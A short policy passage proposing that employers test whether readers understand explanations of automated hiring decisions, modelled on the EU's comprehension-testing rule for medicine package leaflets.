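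Regulators could require companies to test whether people understand a disclosure, as the EU already does for the leaflets in medicine packets. Under the European Commission's 2009 guideline on those leaflets, 90% of test readers should be able to find a given piece of information, and 90% of those should understand it, so at least 81% of readers should answer each question correctly. An employer could test its explanations of automated hiring decisions in the same way, by asking readers why the applicant was rejected, which facts the system used and how to object.
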